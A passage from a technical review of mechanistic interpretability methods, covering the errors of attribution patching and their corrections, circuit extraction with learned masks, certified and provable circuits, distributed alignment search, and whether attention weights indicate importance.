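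Their improved method, AtP∗, makes two corrections. One, for queries and keys, is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the two-token example, this gives the correct change of −0.995 in the weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other repair, GradDrop, addresses cancellation by computing the estimates once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging their absolute values. If the model in the cancellation example has 12 layers, dropping the layer that reacts gives 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. AtP∗ divides the sum by 11, one less than the number of layers, which gives 0.10. This matches the true size exactly only by coincidence, but the component's score is no longer near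 zero. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, and it helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

### Averaging the slope along the way

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the starting point by an average of slopes between the two activations. With $T$ steps, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{IG}} = \delta\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\Big|_{\,h + \frac{i-0.5}{T}\delta}$$

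The formula measures each slope in the middle of its step. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that the original implementation for circuits measured slopes at the end of each step, which is less accurate for the same amount of computation. The error falls as $1/T^2$ for midpoints but only as $1/T$ for endpoints. In the product example, five midpoints give a drop of exactly 180, while five endpoints that include $X = 3$ give 216.

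For the saturated attention weight, five midpoints give −1.005, close to the true −0.995. This accuracy depends on one of them falling in the steep middle of the sigmoid. If the gap goes from 30 to −30, the true change is −1. Four midpoints all miss the steep part and give −0.017. Five give −3.0, because one falls at the steepest point and its gradient is applied to a fifth of the distance. *EAP-GP* (2025) finds that straight paths can get stuck in flat regions like the two ends of the sigmoid, and proposes using the model's gradients to choose each step of the path.

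Integrated gradients can move one component at a time or all of them together. Moving one at a time gives each component a score that approaches the true effect of swapping it as the number of steps $T$ grows, but needs $T$ backward passes per component. Moving all of them together needs only $T$ passes in total, but each component's score also reflects its interactions with the others.

### The second-order error

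Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the next term in the approximation:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the output score and describes how the slopes change as the activation changes. The term $\delta^\top H \delta$ is therefore the curvature in the direction of the swap. Computing it doesn't require the whole matrix, only a second backward pass through the gradient. Adding half of it to the estimate gives the corrected estimate. Dividing it by the estimate gives a reliability score:

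$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score of 0.1 means the leading error is a tenth of the estimate. At a score of 1, the error can be as large as the estimate. If one correction isn't accurate enough, an analyst can split the swap into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one, which lowers the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

Applied to the two examples, the methods give:

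| | Saturated attention | Product |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.995 | −180 |
| Attribution patching | −0.030 | −360 |
| One second-order correction | −0.206 | −180 |
| Five corrected steps | −0.991 | −180 |
| Integrated gradients, five midpoints | −1.005 | −180 |
| Reliability score | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The correction is exact for the product, which has no higher-order terms. For the saturated weight, the estimate is still almost five times too small after one correction, but the high reliability score is a clear warning.

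A low score is weaker evidence, because it depends only on curvature at the starting point. If the swap changes the attention gap from 0 to −6, the weight changes by −0.50, but the estimate is −1.50. The reliability score is still zero, because a sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint.

### Why the component's own curvature is a poor guide

Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation ($r = 0.04$) between the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function $f$ at its input $z$ and the curvature of the whole network's output with respect to that neuron. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger. Using $f''$ for the correction gave errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

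The chain rule explains why. With $a = f(z)$ as the neuron's output,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,f''(z) + \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The local curvature $f''$ affects the error only in proportion to the slope of everything downstream, which differs from neuron to neuron, and the second term comes from later layers. Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network's response and not from the component. Their results for neurons do not fully support this. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for swaps of the neurons' inputs but 4.3% for swaps of their outputs. Swapping a neuron's input has the same true effect as swapping its output, so the difference in error must come from the neuron's own function. The correlation shows that $f''$ alone cannot predict the error, but it does not show that the neuron's function contributes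 little to it. An analyst who scores neurons by their outputs avoids most of this error without extra work.

### Results by model size

The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model has to complete a fact.

| Model | IOI: gradient | IOI: one correction | IOI: five steps | Facts: gradient | Facts: one correction | Facts: five steps |
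|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | – | – | – |
| Pythia, 410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | – | – | – | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The error depends much more on the task than on model size. A single correction made Pythia's IOI estimates worse, because the swaps changed the activations so much that one step overshot. The error is much smaller for the typical head than for these five. Across all heads, the median relative error of plain attribution patching was between 4% and 7% in the four models where Zhang and Wang measured it.

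The large errors that remain on facts are puzzling, because with enough steps both the stepwise correction and integrated gradients on single heads should approach the true effect. On Gemma 2 2B, their errors are almost the same, at 40.7% and 40.6%. On Pythia's IOI task, raising the number of integration steps from 10 to 35 did not reduce the error (17.3% and 18.5%). Since the two methods agree with each other but not with the swaps, they have probably converged on something slightly different from what the swaps measured, perhaps because they covered different token positions than the swaps did. If so, curvature causes only part of the error in the table.

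On the larger models, one correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours, while integrated gradients on single heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama 3.1 8B. The correction is faster because it handles all components in one shared pass, but that pass mixes in the interactions between them. For example, if the output is the product of two components, swapping either one alone has an exactly linear effect and needs no correction, but the shared pass adds one anyway.

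In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated names in the IOI task. Its true effect, 0.765, is the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit of the 20 top-ranked heads would have left it out. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which would put the head in the circuit. The head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the cut-off of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use.

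That cut-off catches most bad estimates but also raises many false alarms. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% and caught 89% of those whose estimate was off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. The score works much better when the quarter of components with the smallest effects is excluded. Among the rest, a badly estimated component had a higher score than a well estimated one more than 97% of the time.

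### Calibrating with a few exact swaps

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real swaps to measure the errors in gradient estimates. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. The paper's method, Guided-AP, swaps a small sample of components, chosen to cover the whole range of estimated sizes, and adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. If the errors in the sample are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, it adds 0.03, whereas the mean would be 0.124 because of the outlier. It uses its remaining swaps on the components with the largest estimates.

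With 256 swaps for each layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to check only the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Guided-AP made no real difference in finding the ten most important neurons on Gemma, since checking the largest estimates already found nearly all of them.

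Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct the component's estimated average effect on new ones. This cut the error in those averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the IOI task with Qwen2.5-7B. An analyst should therefore test a learned correction on held-out swaps before using it.

### A robot model in which the estimate failed

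In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and measured how much each layer contributed to the change in the predicted movement. The estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with the results of real swaps for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for $\pi_{0.5}$, which is indistinguishable from zero.

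The worst errors in $\pi_{0.5}$ came from reversed directions. In four layers, the estimate was between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effect was strongly negative, roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Someone using gradients to find where the robot processes "left" and "right" would have dismissed these layers. Even without the reversed directions, the correlation was only 0.097.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that non-linear interactions accumulate over the later layers, and that reversed directions may push the model past a threshold. They swapped the attention output of whole layers, a larger change than swapping a single head. The size of the change can't be the full explanation, since they also swapped whole layers in GR00T. Only the real swaps, not the gradients, distinguished the reliable model from the unreliable one.

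### Screen, flag and re-measure

These results support a procedure that uses gradients to decide where to look and swaps to decide what to report:

1. Choose a score such as the logit difference, use the outputs of neurons rather than their inputs, and recompute the softmax for queries and keys.
2. On a new model or task, swap a few dozen components from across the range of estimates. If estimates and swaps are unrelated, as in $\pi_{0.5}$, do not use the gradient ranking.
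3. Estimate the effect of every component by gradient.
4. Flag components with a reliability score above 0.3, or above 0.1 if the budget allows. On GPT-2's IOI task, correcting only the components above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, at 28% of the cost.
5. Swap the flagged components and those with the largest estimates, and report the measured effects.
6. Put a limit on what the screen may have missed. Kramár and colleagues swap random groups of the remaining components and compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper bound on the largest missed effect at a chosen level of confidence, if the effects of components roughly add up.

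The gradient estimate is enough without further swaps if it is only used to draw up a shortlist and a trial sample has shown that it tracks the swap results. Unimportant components on the list take some time to test, but the swaps in step 5 remove them. The estimate is also usually adequate for the outputs of single neurons. A claim about the size or direction of an effect needs a swap. So does a claim that a component plays no part in a behaviour, because saturation and cancellation both produce estimates near zero.

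Swapping one component at a time can miss redundancy, even inside a single attention head. Edin and colleagues describe a head that gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens carrying the same information. Suppressing either token's score moves its weight to the other, so the head's output changes only when both are suppressed. They found this pattern in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. Their method, GIM, changes the gradient to approximate the effect of suppressing several scores together. Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but they measured accuracy against single swaps, which GIM is not designed to predict. An auditor who needs to know whether a behaviour would survive the removal of several components has to swap them together.

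## Extracting a circuit with a learned mask

Swapping several components together brings back the problem of too many subsets. The problem is worse for the connections between components, because GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of them. To learn a mask, the analyst puts an adjustable gate on each connection and trains all the gates at once, so each gate's value depends on the others. The analyst then rounds every gate to 0 or 1, and the connections that stay open are the circuit.

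### The procedure

The best-known version is Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. It uses the same kind of prompt pairs as activation patching. Let $y_j$ be the output of component $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the altered one. With a gate $z_{ji}$ on the connection from $j$ to $i$, component $i$ receives

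$$\sum_{j<i} \big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big)$$

The model's own weights stay frozen. The training loss has two parts. One is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the gated model's output. The other pushes the share of closed gates, $s$, towards a target $t$:

$$\lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

The target rises from 0 during training, often to a value above 1. The gates can never reach that value, so training keeps pushing more of them to close. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component its own gate, because the search had trouble removing enough with connection gates alone.

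They tested the rounded circuits on held-out prompts. The table shows results on the IOI task with 30 sentence templates, after each method had removed 96.6% of the connections. ACDC is an older method that tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal changes the output little.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
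| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| Gradient scores | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Guessing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a useful circuit at this size. It also recovered exactly the right connections in two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, so their circuits were already known. The circuit it found in CodeLlama-13B used 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million connections and evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. That run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

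### The hard concrete gate at its usual settings

Edge Pruning uses the hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues, with the usual stretch from −0.1 to 1.1. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, give the standard formula for the noisy value $s$ before the stretch. The gate draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\Big)\right)$$

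where $\log\alpha$ is the trainable number, or logit, and $\beta = 2/3$ is the temperature. After the stretch and cut-off, the gate is exactly 0 when $s$ is below $1/12$. At a logit of 0, this happens when $u$ is below 0.168, so the gate is closed in 17% of draws. By symmetry it is fully open in another 17%, and in the remaining 66% it is fractional.

The sparsity loss doesn't use the gate's average value, which is 0.5 here. It uses the probability that the gate is not exactly 0:

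$$\sigma\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right) = \sigma(0 + 1.60) = 0.83$$

| Logit | Exactly 0 | Fractional | Exactly 1 | Counted as present | Value without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 20% | 0 |
| −1.5 | 48% | 48% | 4% | 52% | 0.12 |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% | 83% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 4% | 48% | 48% | 96% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 99% | 1 |

(Bhaskar and colleagues print the formula with the noise multiplied by 2/3 instead of divided by it. An undecided gate would then close in only 3% of draws.)

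Counting an undecided gate as 83% present encourages training to open or close it. Two undecided gates add 1.66 to the penalty, whereas one open and one closed gate add about 1. A penalty on the average gate value would add 1 in both cases. The drawback is that the count during training can differ greatly from the size of the final circuit. A thousand undecided gates count as 832 connections, but rounding their noise-free values at a common threshold keeps either all of them or none.

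### Where to put the threshold

Bhaskar and colleagues choose the threshold by averaging all the gate values and searching for the cutoff that keeps that fraction of the gates. It usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. This rule would have helped in the earlier example of 100 gates, where any one gate was enough but training left each at 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 closes them all. With an average of 0.01, the rule keeps one gate in 100, which is the right number, provided the gate values differ slightly so that a threshold can separate one from the rest. Which gate is kept would then depend on chance in training.

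Haider and colleagues instead keep every gate with a logit above −1.6, the point where the sparsity loss counts it as half present. This rule fully opens a gate with a logit of −1.5, which passes on average only 21% of the original signal during training. A threshold of 0.5 on the noise-free value would close that gate, along with all the others that have logits between −1.6 and 0 and that Haider and colleagues' rule keeps.

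Bhaskar and colleagues report faithfulness only for rounded circuits, so their figures include any loss from rounding but do not separate it from other errors. Gerlach splits the shortfall of a rounded network into three parts, due to imperfect training, the relaxation and the conversion to hard values, and notes that the last can be negative because rounding sometimes helps. To measure that part for a circuit, an analyst only has to run the same held-out prompts through the soft mask and the rounded one and compare the results.

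A common precaution is to push the gates towards 0 and 1 before rounding. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) trains with soft masks, evaluates with hard ones, and adds a penalty of $\tfrac12 v(1-v)$ for a mask value $v$, so the penalty is highest at $v = 0.5$. This may not be enough on its own, since Gerlach's proof for logic gate networks shows that a network of nearly certain units can still round badly.

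### Keeping the gates hard during training

DiscoGP, the method of Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, uses only hard gates in the forward pass. Each gate with logit $l$ draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ and computes a Gumbel-sigmoid score:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{l - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right)$$

The gate is 1 if $s$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and a straight-through estimator supplies the gradient. The gate opens with probability exactly $\sigma(l)$. The sparsity loss penalizes this same probability, so a gate that is equally likely to be open or closed counts as 0.5.

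Noise still makes the circuits sampled during training differ from the final one. A gate with a logit of 1 opens in 73% of draws, so ten such gates are all open in only about 4% of draws. If the analyst builds the final circuit by opening every gate with a positive logit, all ten are open.

OpenAI researchers removed the noise too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) pass each mask parameter through a step function that turns a node on if its parameter is positive and off otherwise. The backward pass replaces the step's zero slope with the slope of a sigmoid. The last training step therefore already uses the hard circuit, with no discretisation gap. The substitute gradient can still lead to a poor choice of nodes, and Gao and colleagues had to remove by hand a few that hardly affected the task.

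| | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP | OpenAI's node masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate controls | a connection | a connection or a single weight | a neuron or channel |
| Gate values in training | 0, 1 or fractional, at random | 0 or 1, at random | 0 or 1, without noise |
| Replacement for a removed part | activation on an altered prompt | zero | average activation |
| Change after training | noise off and rounding | noise off | none |

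These methods differ in too many ways for their results to show which type of gate is best. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, made a more direct comparison. IBCircuit gives each component a soft gate $\lambda$ and mixes its activation $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same average and spread:

$$\hat h = \lambda h + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

This method doesn't require an altered prompt, and a half-open gate destroys information instead of only weakening the signal. After training, the analyst chooses how many components to keep and takes those with the highest $\lambda$.

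Bian and colleagues replaced the soft gates with hard concrete ones and compared the resulting GPT-2 circuits on the greater-than task, in which the model completes a year with a later one. They conclude that soft gates are better for circuits large enough to preserve the model's ability, and hard concrete gates for very small ones. But in describing their results they also say the opposite, that circuits found with hard concrete gates performed the task better except when they had fewer than about 45 attention heads. Because of this contradiction, and because they tested only one task on one small model, the experiment doesn't settle which gate to use.

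### What a rounded circuit has to pass

The value that replaces a removed connection matters as much as the gate. Yu and colleagues set removed connections to zero because they consider it too lenient a test to replace them with activations from an altered prompt. On IOI, those activations had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals, compared with 0.597 for activations from an unrelated sentence. With everything else set to zero, ACDC's circuit chose the right name 51.6% of the time, close to chance, while DiscoGP's circuit, with 3% of the connections, chose it every time.

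Haider and colleagues argue the reverse. Setting activations to zero puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and the mask search may then assemble a new solution from the model's parts instead of finding the one it uses. This is a serious possibility, since even untrained networks contain subnetworks that can solve a task. The high similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks. An altered prompt is meant to change only the detail that determines the answer, so its activations should be similar even if they contain no information about the answer.

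A circuit can also score well on the task without being faithful to the model. In Haider and colleagues' comparison on IOI, DiscoGP's circuit scored the right name 8.75 logits above the wrong one, compared with 3.62 for Edge Pruning's. But DiscoGP's output was much further from the full model's, with a KL divergence of 6.69 compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. DiscoGP's training rewards the right answer, so its circuit can give that answer a high score while its other predictions are far from the model's.

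Some tests also evaluate a larger circuit than the one reported. If a circuit contains one of a head's 500 outgoing connections, a source-level test leaves all 500 intact, while an edge-level test keeps only that one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that source-level tests raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

A faithful circuit may also be unnecessary, because the rest of the model can perform the task without it. Zheng and colleagues removed circuits found by various methods and measured the drop in accuracy. On IOI in GPT-2, accuracy fell by 96% for their own method and 71% for activation patching, but not at all for a version of Edge Pruning that masks components instead of connections. Removing the circuits from IBCircuit, where it found any, made no difference either. These baselines may have failed to train properly.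 On both Llama and Qwen models, the adapted Edge Pruning selected circuits of the same average size for two different tasks, and removing them did no more damage than removing random components.

### Exact selection from inexact scores

Integer programming avoids soft gates altogether. It takes a score $a_e$ for each connection, here from gradients, and finds the best hard selection directly:

$$\max \sum_e a_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k, \qquad x_e \in \{0,1\}$$

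Further constraints ensure that every component in the circuit has a selected connection leading in and one leading out. The usual alternative is a greedy procedure that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring connection that feeds into the circuit built so far.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, compared the two on six combinations of model and task. In early experiments, integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores, but they were hardly more faithful. On validation data, it reduced the distance between circuit and model in three cases and increased it in the other three. For IOI, the distance fell from 0.041 to 0.037 on GPT-2 but rose from 0.056 to 0.065 on Gemma 2.

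The selection is exact, but the total score is a rough substitute for faithfulness. It adds up the connections' scores as if they were independent, so information carried by two connections is counted twice. The scores are also noisy, and on IOI in GPT-2, 9.1% of connections had a positive score on some resamples of the data and a negative one on others. When Nikankin and colleagues kept only connections with a consistent sign, a measure of how well circuits perform the task improved in all six cases, although the circuits' distance from the model's own behaviour grew in four. Integer programming also becomes slow as the number of connections grows. Improving the scores would probably help circuits more than improving the solver.

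### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even perfect rounding doesn't make a circuit unique. If two connections carry the same signal and the task needs one of them, the masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally small and faithful. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three tasks, with different random starting points. Circuits for the same task had almost the same size and faithfulness, but two of them typically shared only 50% to 70% of the connections that appeared in either.

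Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits as different from each other as possible. They trained a DiscoGP mask on GPT-2, then a second with a penalty on every connection the first had used. Both circuits solved IOI with 100% accuracy when everything outside them was set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in either. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and for each of the three, a new search could find a good circuit without it.

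This is strong evidence that passing the usual tests doesn't make a circuit *the* mechanism, but weaker evidence that the model normally runs both circuits side by side. Without the first circuit, the model's accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to the second circuit, or it works only when most of the model is silent. The three-connection result makes the latter more plausible. Haider and colleagues' objection to zeros would then apply, since the search may have built a solution that the intact model doesn't use.

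Makou and colleagues studied how circuits vary when nothing forces them to differ. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D" and later "A B C" and has to continue with "D". The prompts differed only in how common their tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but this was weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because connections specific to one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits.

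Makou and colleagues' tests can detect separate mechanisms where they exist. When they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, the same procedure found different connections and different functions. The copying result therefore supports treating most of the variation as a by-product of extraction. An auditor who compares the circuits of two models, or of one model on two kinds of text, should first check whether each circuit also works in the other setting. Running the extraction several times and keeping the connections that most runs select gives a more stable set of connections.

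### What certified and provable circuits guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn repeated extraction into a formal guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, extract a circuit from what remains, and repeat this many times. A component is certified as in the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, and as out if more than $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains. With high confidence, certified decisions stay the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

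$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the guarantee covers 5 edits, but each run uses only about 10 of every 100 examples. Deleting half the examples instead gives $r = 0$, so the guarantee covers no edits. The certified language circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with the same or higher accuracy.

A circuit can be stable under changes to the data without being unique. If the extraction method always picks the same one of two equally good circuits, the certificate shows that this choice is stable but gives no information about the other circuit. If the extraction method picks each of two interchangeable connections half the time, the certification method abstains on both, and the certified circuit may lack a function that the model needs.

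Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, directly prove that a circuit is faithful. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs for every input in a continuous region. Their tests on standard image models from verification research showed that circuits chosen from sampled inputs could stop being faithful after tiny changes to the input.

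Even a proof of faithfulness can hold for several circuits. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs and six components, whose outputs it combines by exclusive or (XOR):

| Component | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ | $v_4$ | $v_5$ | $v_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | 0 |

The repeated terms cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ also outputs $x_2$ on every input, and so does $\{v_2, v_4\}$, which shares no component with it. Removing anything from either circuit breaks it. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is also correct and fails if any single component is removed, but it stays correct if $v_2$ and $v_3$ are removed together. A search that removes components one at a time can therefore stop at a circuit three times as large as necessary.

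### Learning which part of a state to copy

Instead of choosing among connections, an analyst can look for a concept within a single activation list. The discrete version of this search copies some entries from one run to another and leaves the rest alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) smooths it by allowing any direction $d$ of length 1, which may combine all entries. If $h_b$ is the state on the base prompt and $\Delta$ the difference from the state on the source prompt, DAS replaces $h_b$ by

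$$h_b + (d\cdot\Delta)\,d$$

and trains $d$ so that the model gives the source prompt's answer. Researchers usually take a larger change in the answer as stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept.

Copying the learned part of a state often changes the answer more than copying the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026). If the output responds to the state with slope $w$ and the two states differ by $\Delta$, copying the whole state changes the output by about $w\cdot\Delta$, while copying only the part along a unit direction $d$ changes it by about $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the answer in the opposite direction.

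For example, let $w$ and $\Delta$ both have length 1, with an angle of 60 degrees between them. Copying the whole state has an effect of $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$. The best direction, halfway between them, has an effect of $\cos^2 30^\circ = 0.75$, and the rest has an effect of −0.25. At 78.5 degrees, the best direction has three times the effect of the whole state. Its effect is larger because it leaves out the part that works against the answer, so the larger effect doesn't show that it isolates the concept better.

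Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for DAS, keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours such directions. In six small models, the direction learned for movie-review sentiment in the state just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, to a squared error with the effect of replacing the whole input as its target. This brought the learned effect close to the target across fourteen models, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

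DAS with cross-entropy also found effects at places inside the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect, mostly because the learned direction changed where later layers attended. An auditor could conclude that a model stores a concept in a place that normally contributes nothing to the answer. A hard choice of entries would not prevent this, because copying only the entries that push towards the answer can also have a larger effect than copying the whole state. Researchers should therefore report the effect of copying the whole state beside any learned effect.

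### Training models whose circuits are small

Gao and colleagues changed the model instead of the search for a circuit. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. This hard selection removes most of the candidate connections before the search begins.

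They then used their step-function masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At a given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another indicates whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Replacing every node outside a circuit with its average activation preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged it.

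One circuit also predicted a failure that the researchers had not built into the task. The model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat. The complete model did fail on such lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A prediction about new inputs is better evidence than another ablation on the inputs used to find the circuit.

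A reader could infer more from the diagrams than the causal evidence supports. Some nodes in the quotation circuit respond to other things elsewhere in Python code, so a label such as "quote detector" is reliable only on the quotation task. For the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues removed some redundant components and rescaled others to compensate. A rescaled node is neither switched off nor left as it was in the original model, and merging nodes this way can hide differences in the information they carry. Gao and colleagues consider the merging harmless in this case.

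Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the abilities of leading models. They found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To study existing models, they train a sparse model alongside the original, with translators between the two at every layer. Each translator is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Their results with this method are still preliminary, and a circuit found this way is evidence about the original model only to the extent that the translation preserves the original's computation.

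## Reading attention weights as importance

A transformer uses attention weights to average information from the words in a text rather than to choose among them. The weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map over the text. The map looks like a picture of the words the model used, but because of the averaging, it may not be an accurate one.

### From weight to contribution

For every token $u$ it can read from, an attention head also computes a value vector $v_u$, the information that the token offers to other positions. The head's output at position $t$ is a weighted average of these vectors:

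$$o_t = \sum_u A_{t,u}\, v_u$$

If one weight were 1 and the others 0, the output would be a copy of one token's value vector, and the weight would identify the token used. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the head always mixes. What a token adds to the mix then depends on the length of its value vector as well as on its weight:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
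|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Token A gets 80% of the attention but contributes least, while B contributes more than seven times as much. If the three vectors point the same way, the output has length 0.39. A head that selected only token A would output a vector of length 0.05.

Knowing how much each position contributes still does not show how much each word contributes, because earlier layers have usually mixed information from other words into a position by the time a head reads it. A large contribution from the position of the word "bank" may therefore depend little on the word itself.

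### The debate over recurrent classifiers

In 2019 and 2020, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using small text classifiers. These were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce one hidden state per word. A single attention layer averaged the hidden states, and the classifier based its prediction on that average.

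Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first checked whether attention weights agreed with other measures of a word's importance. The rank correlation between the weights and gradients was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and around 0.1 on messages about hockey or baseball. For a simpler model that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both, which suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the hidden states mix information from different words.

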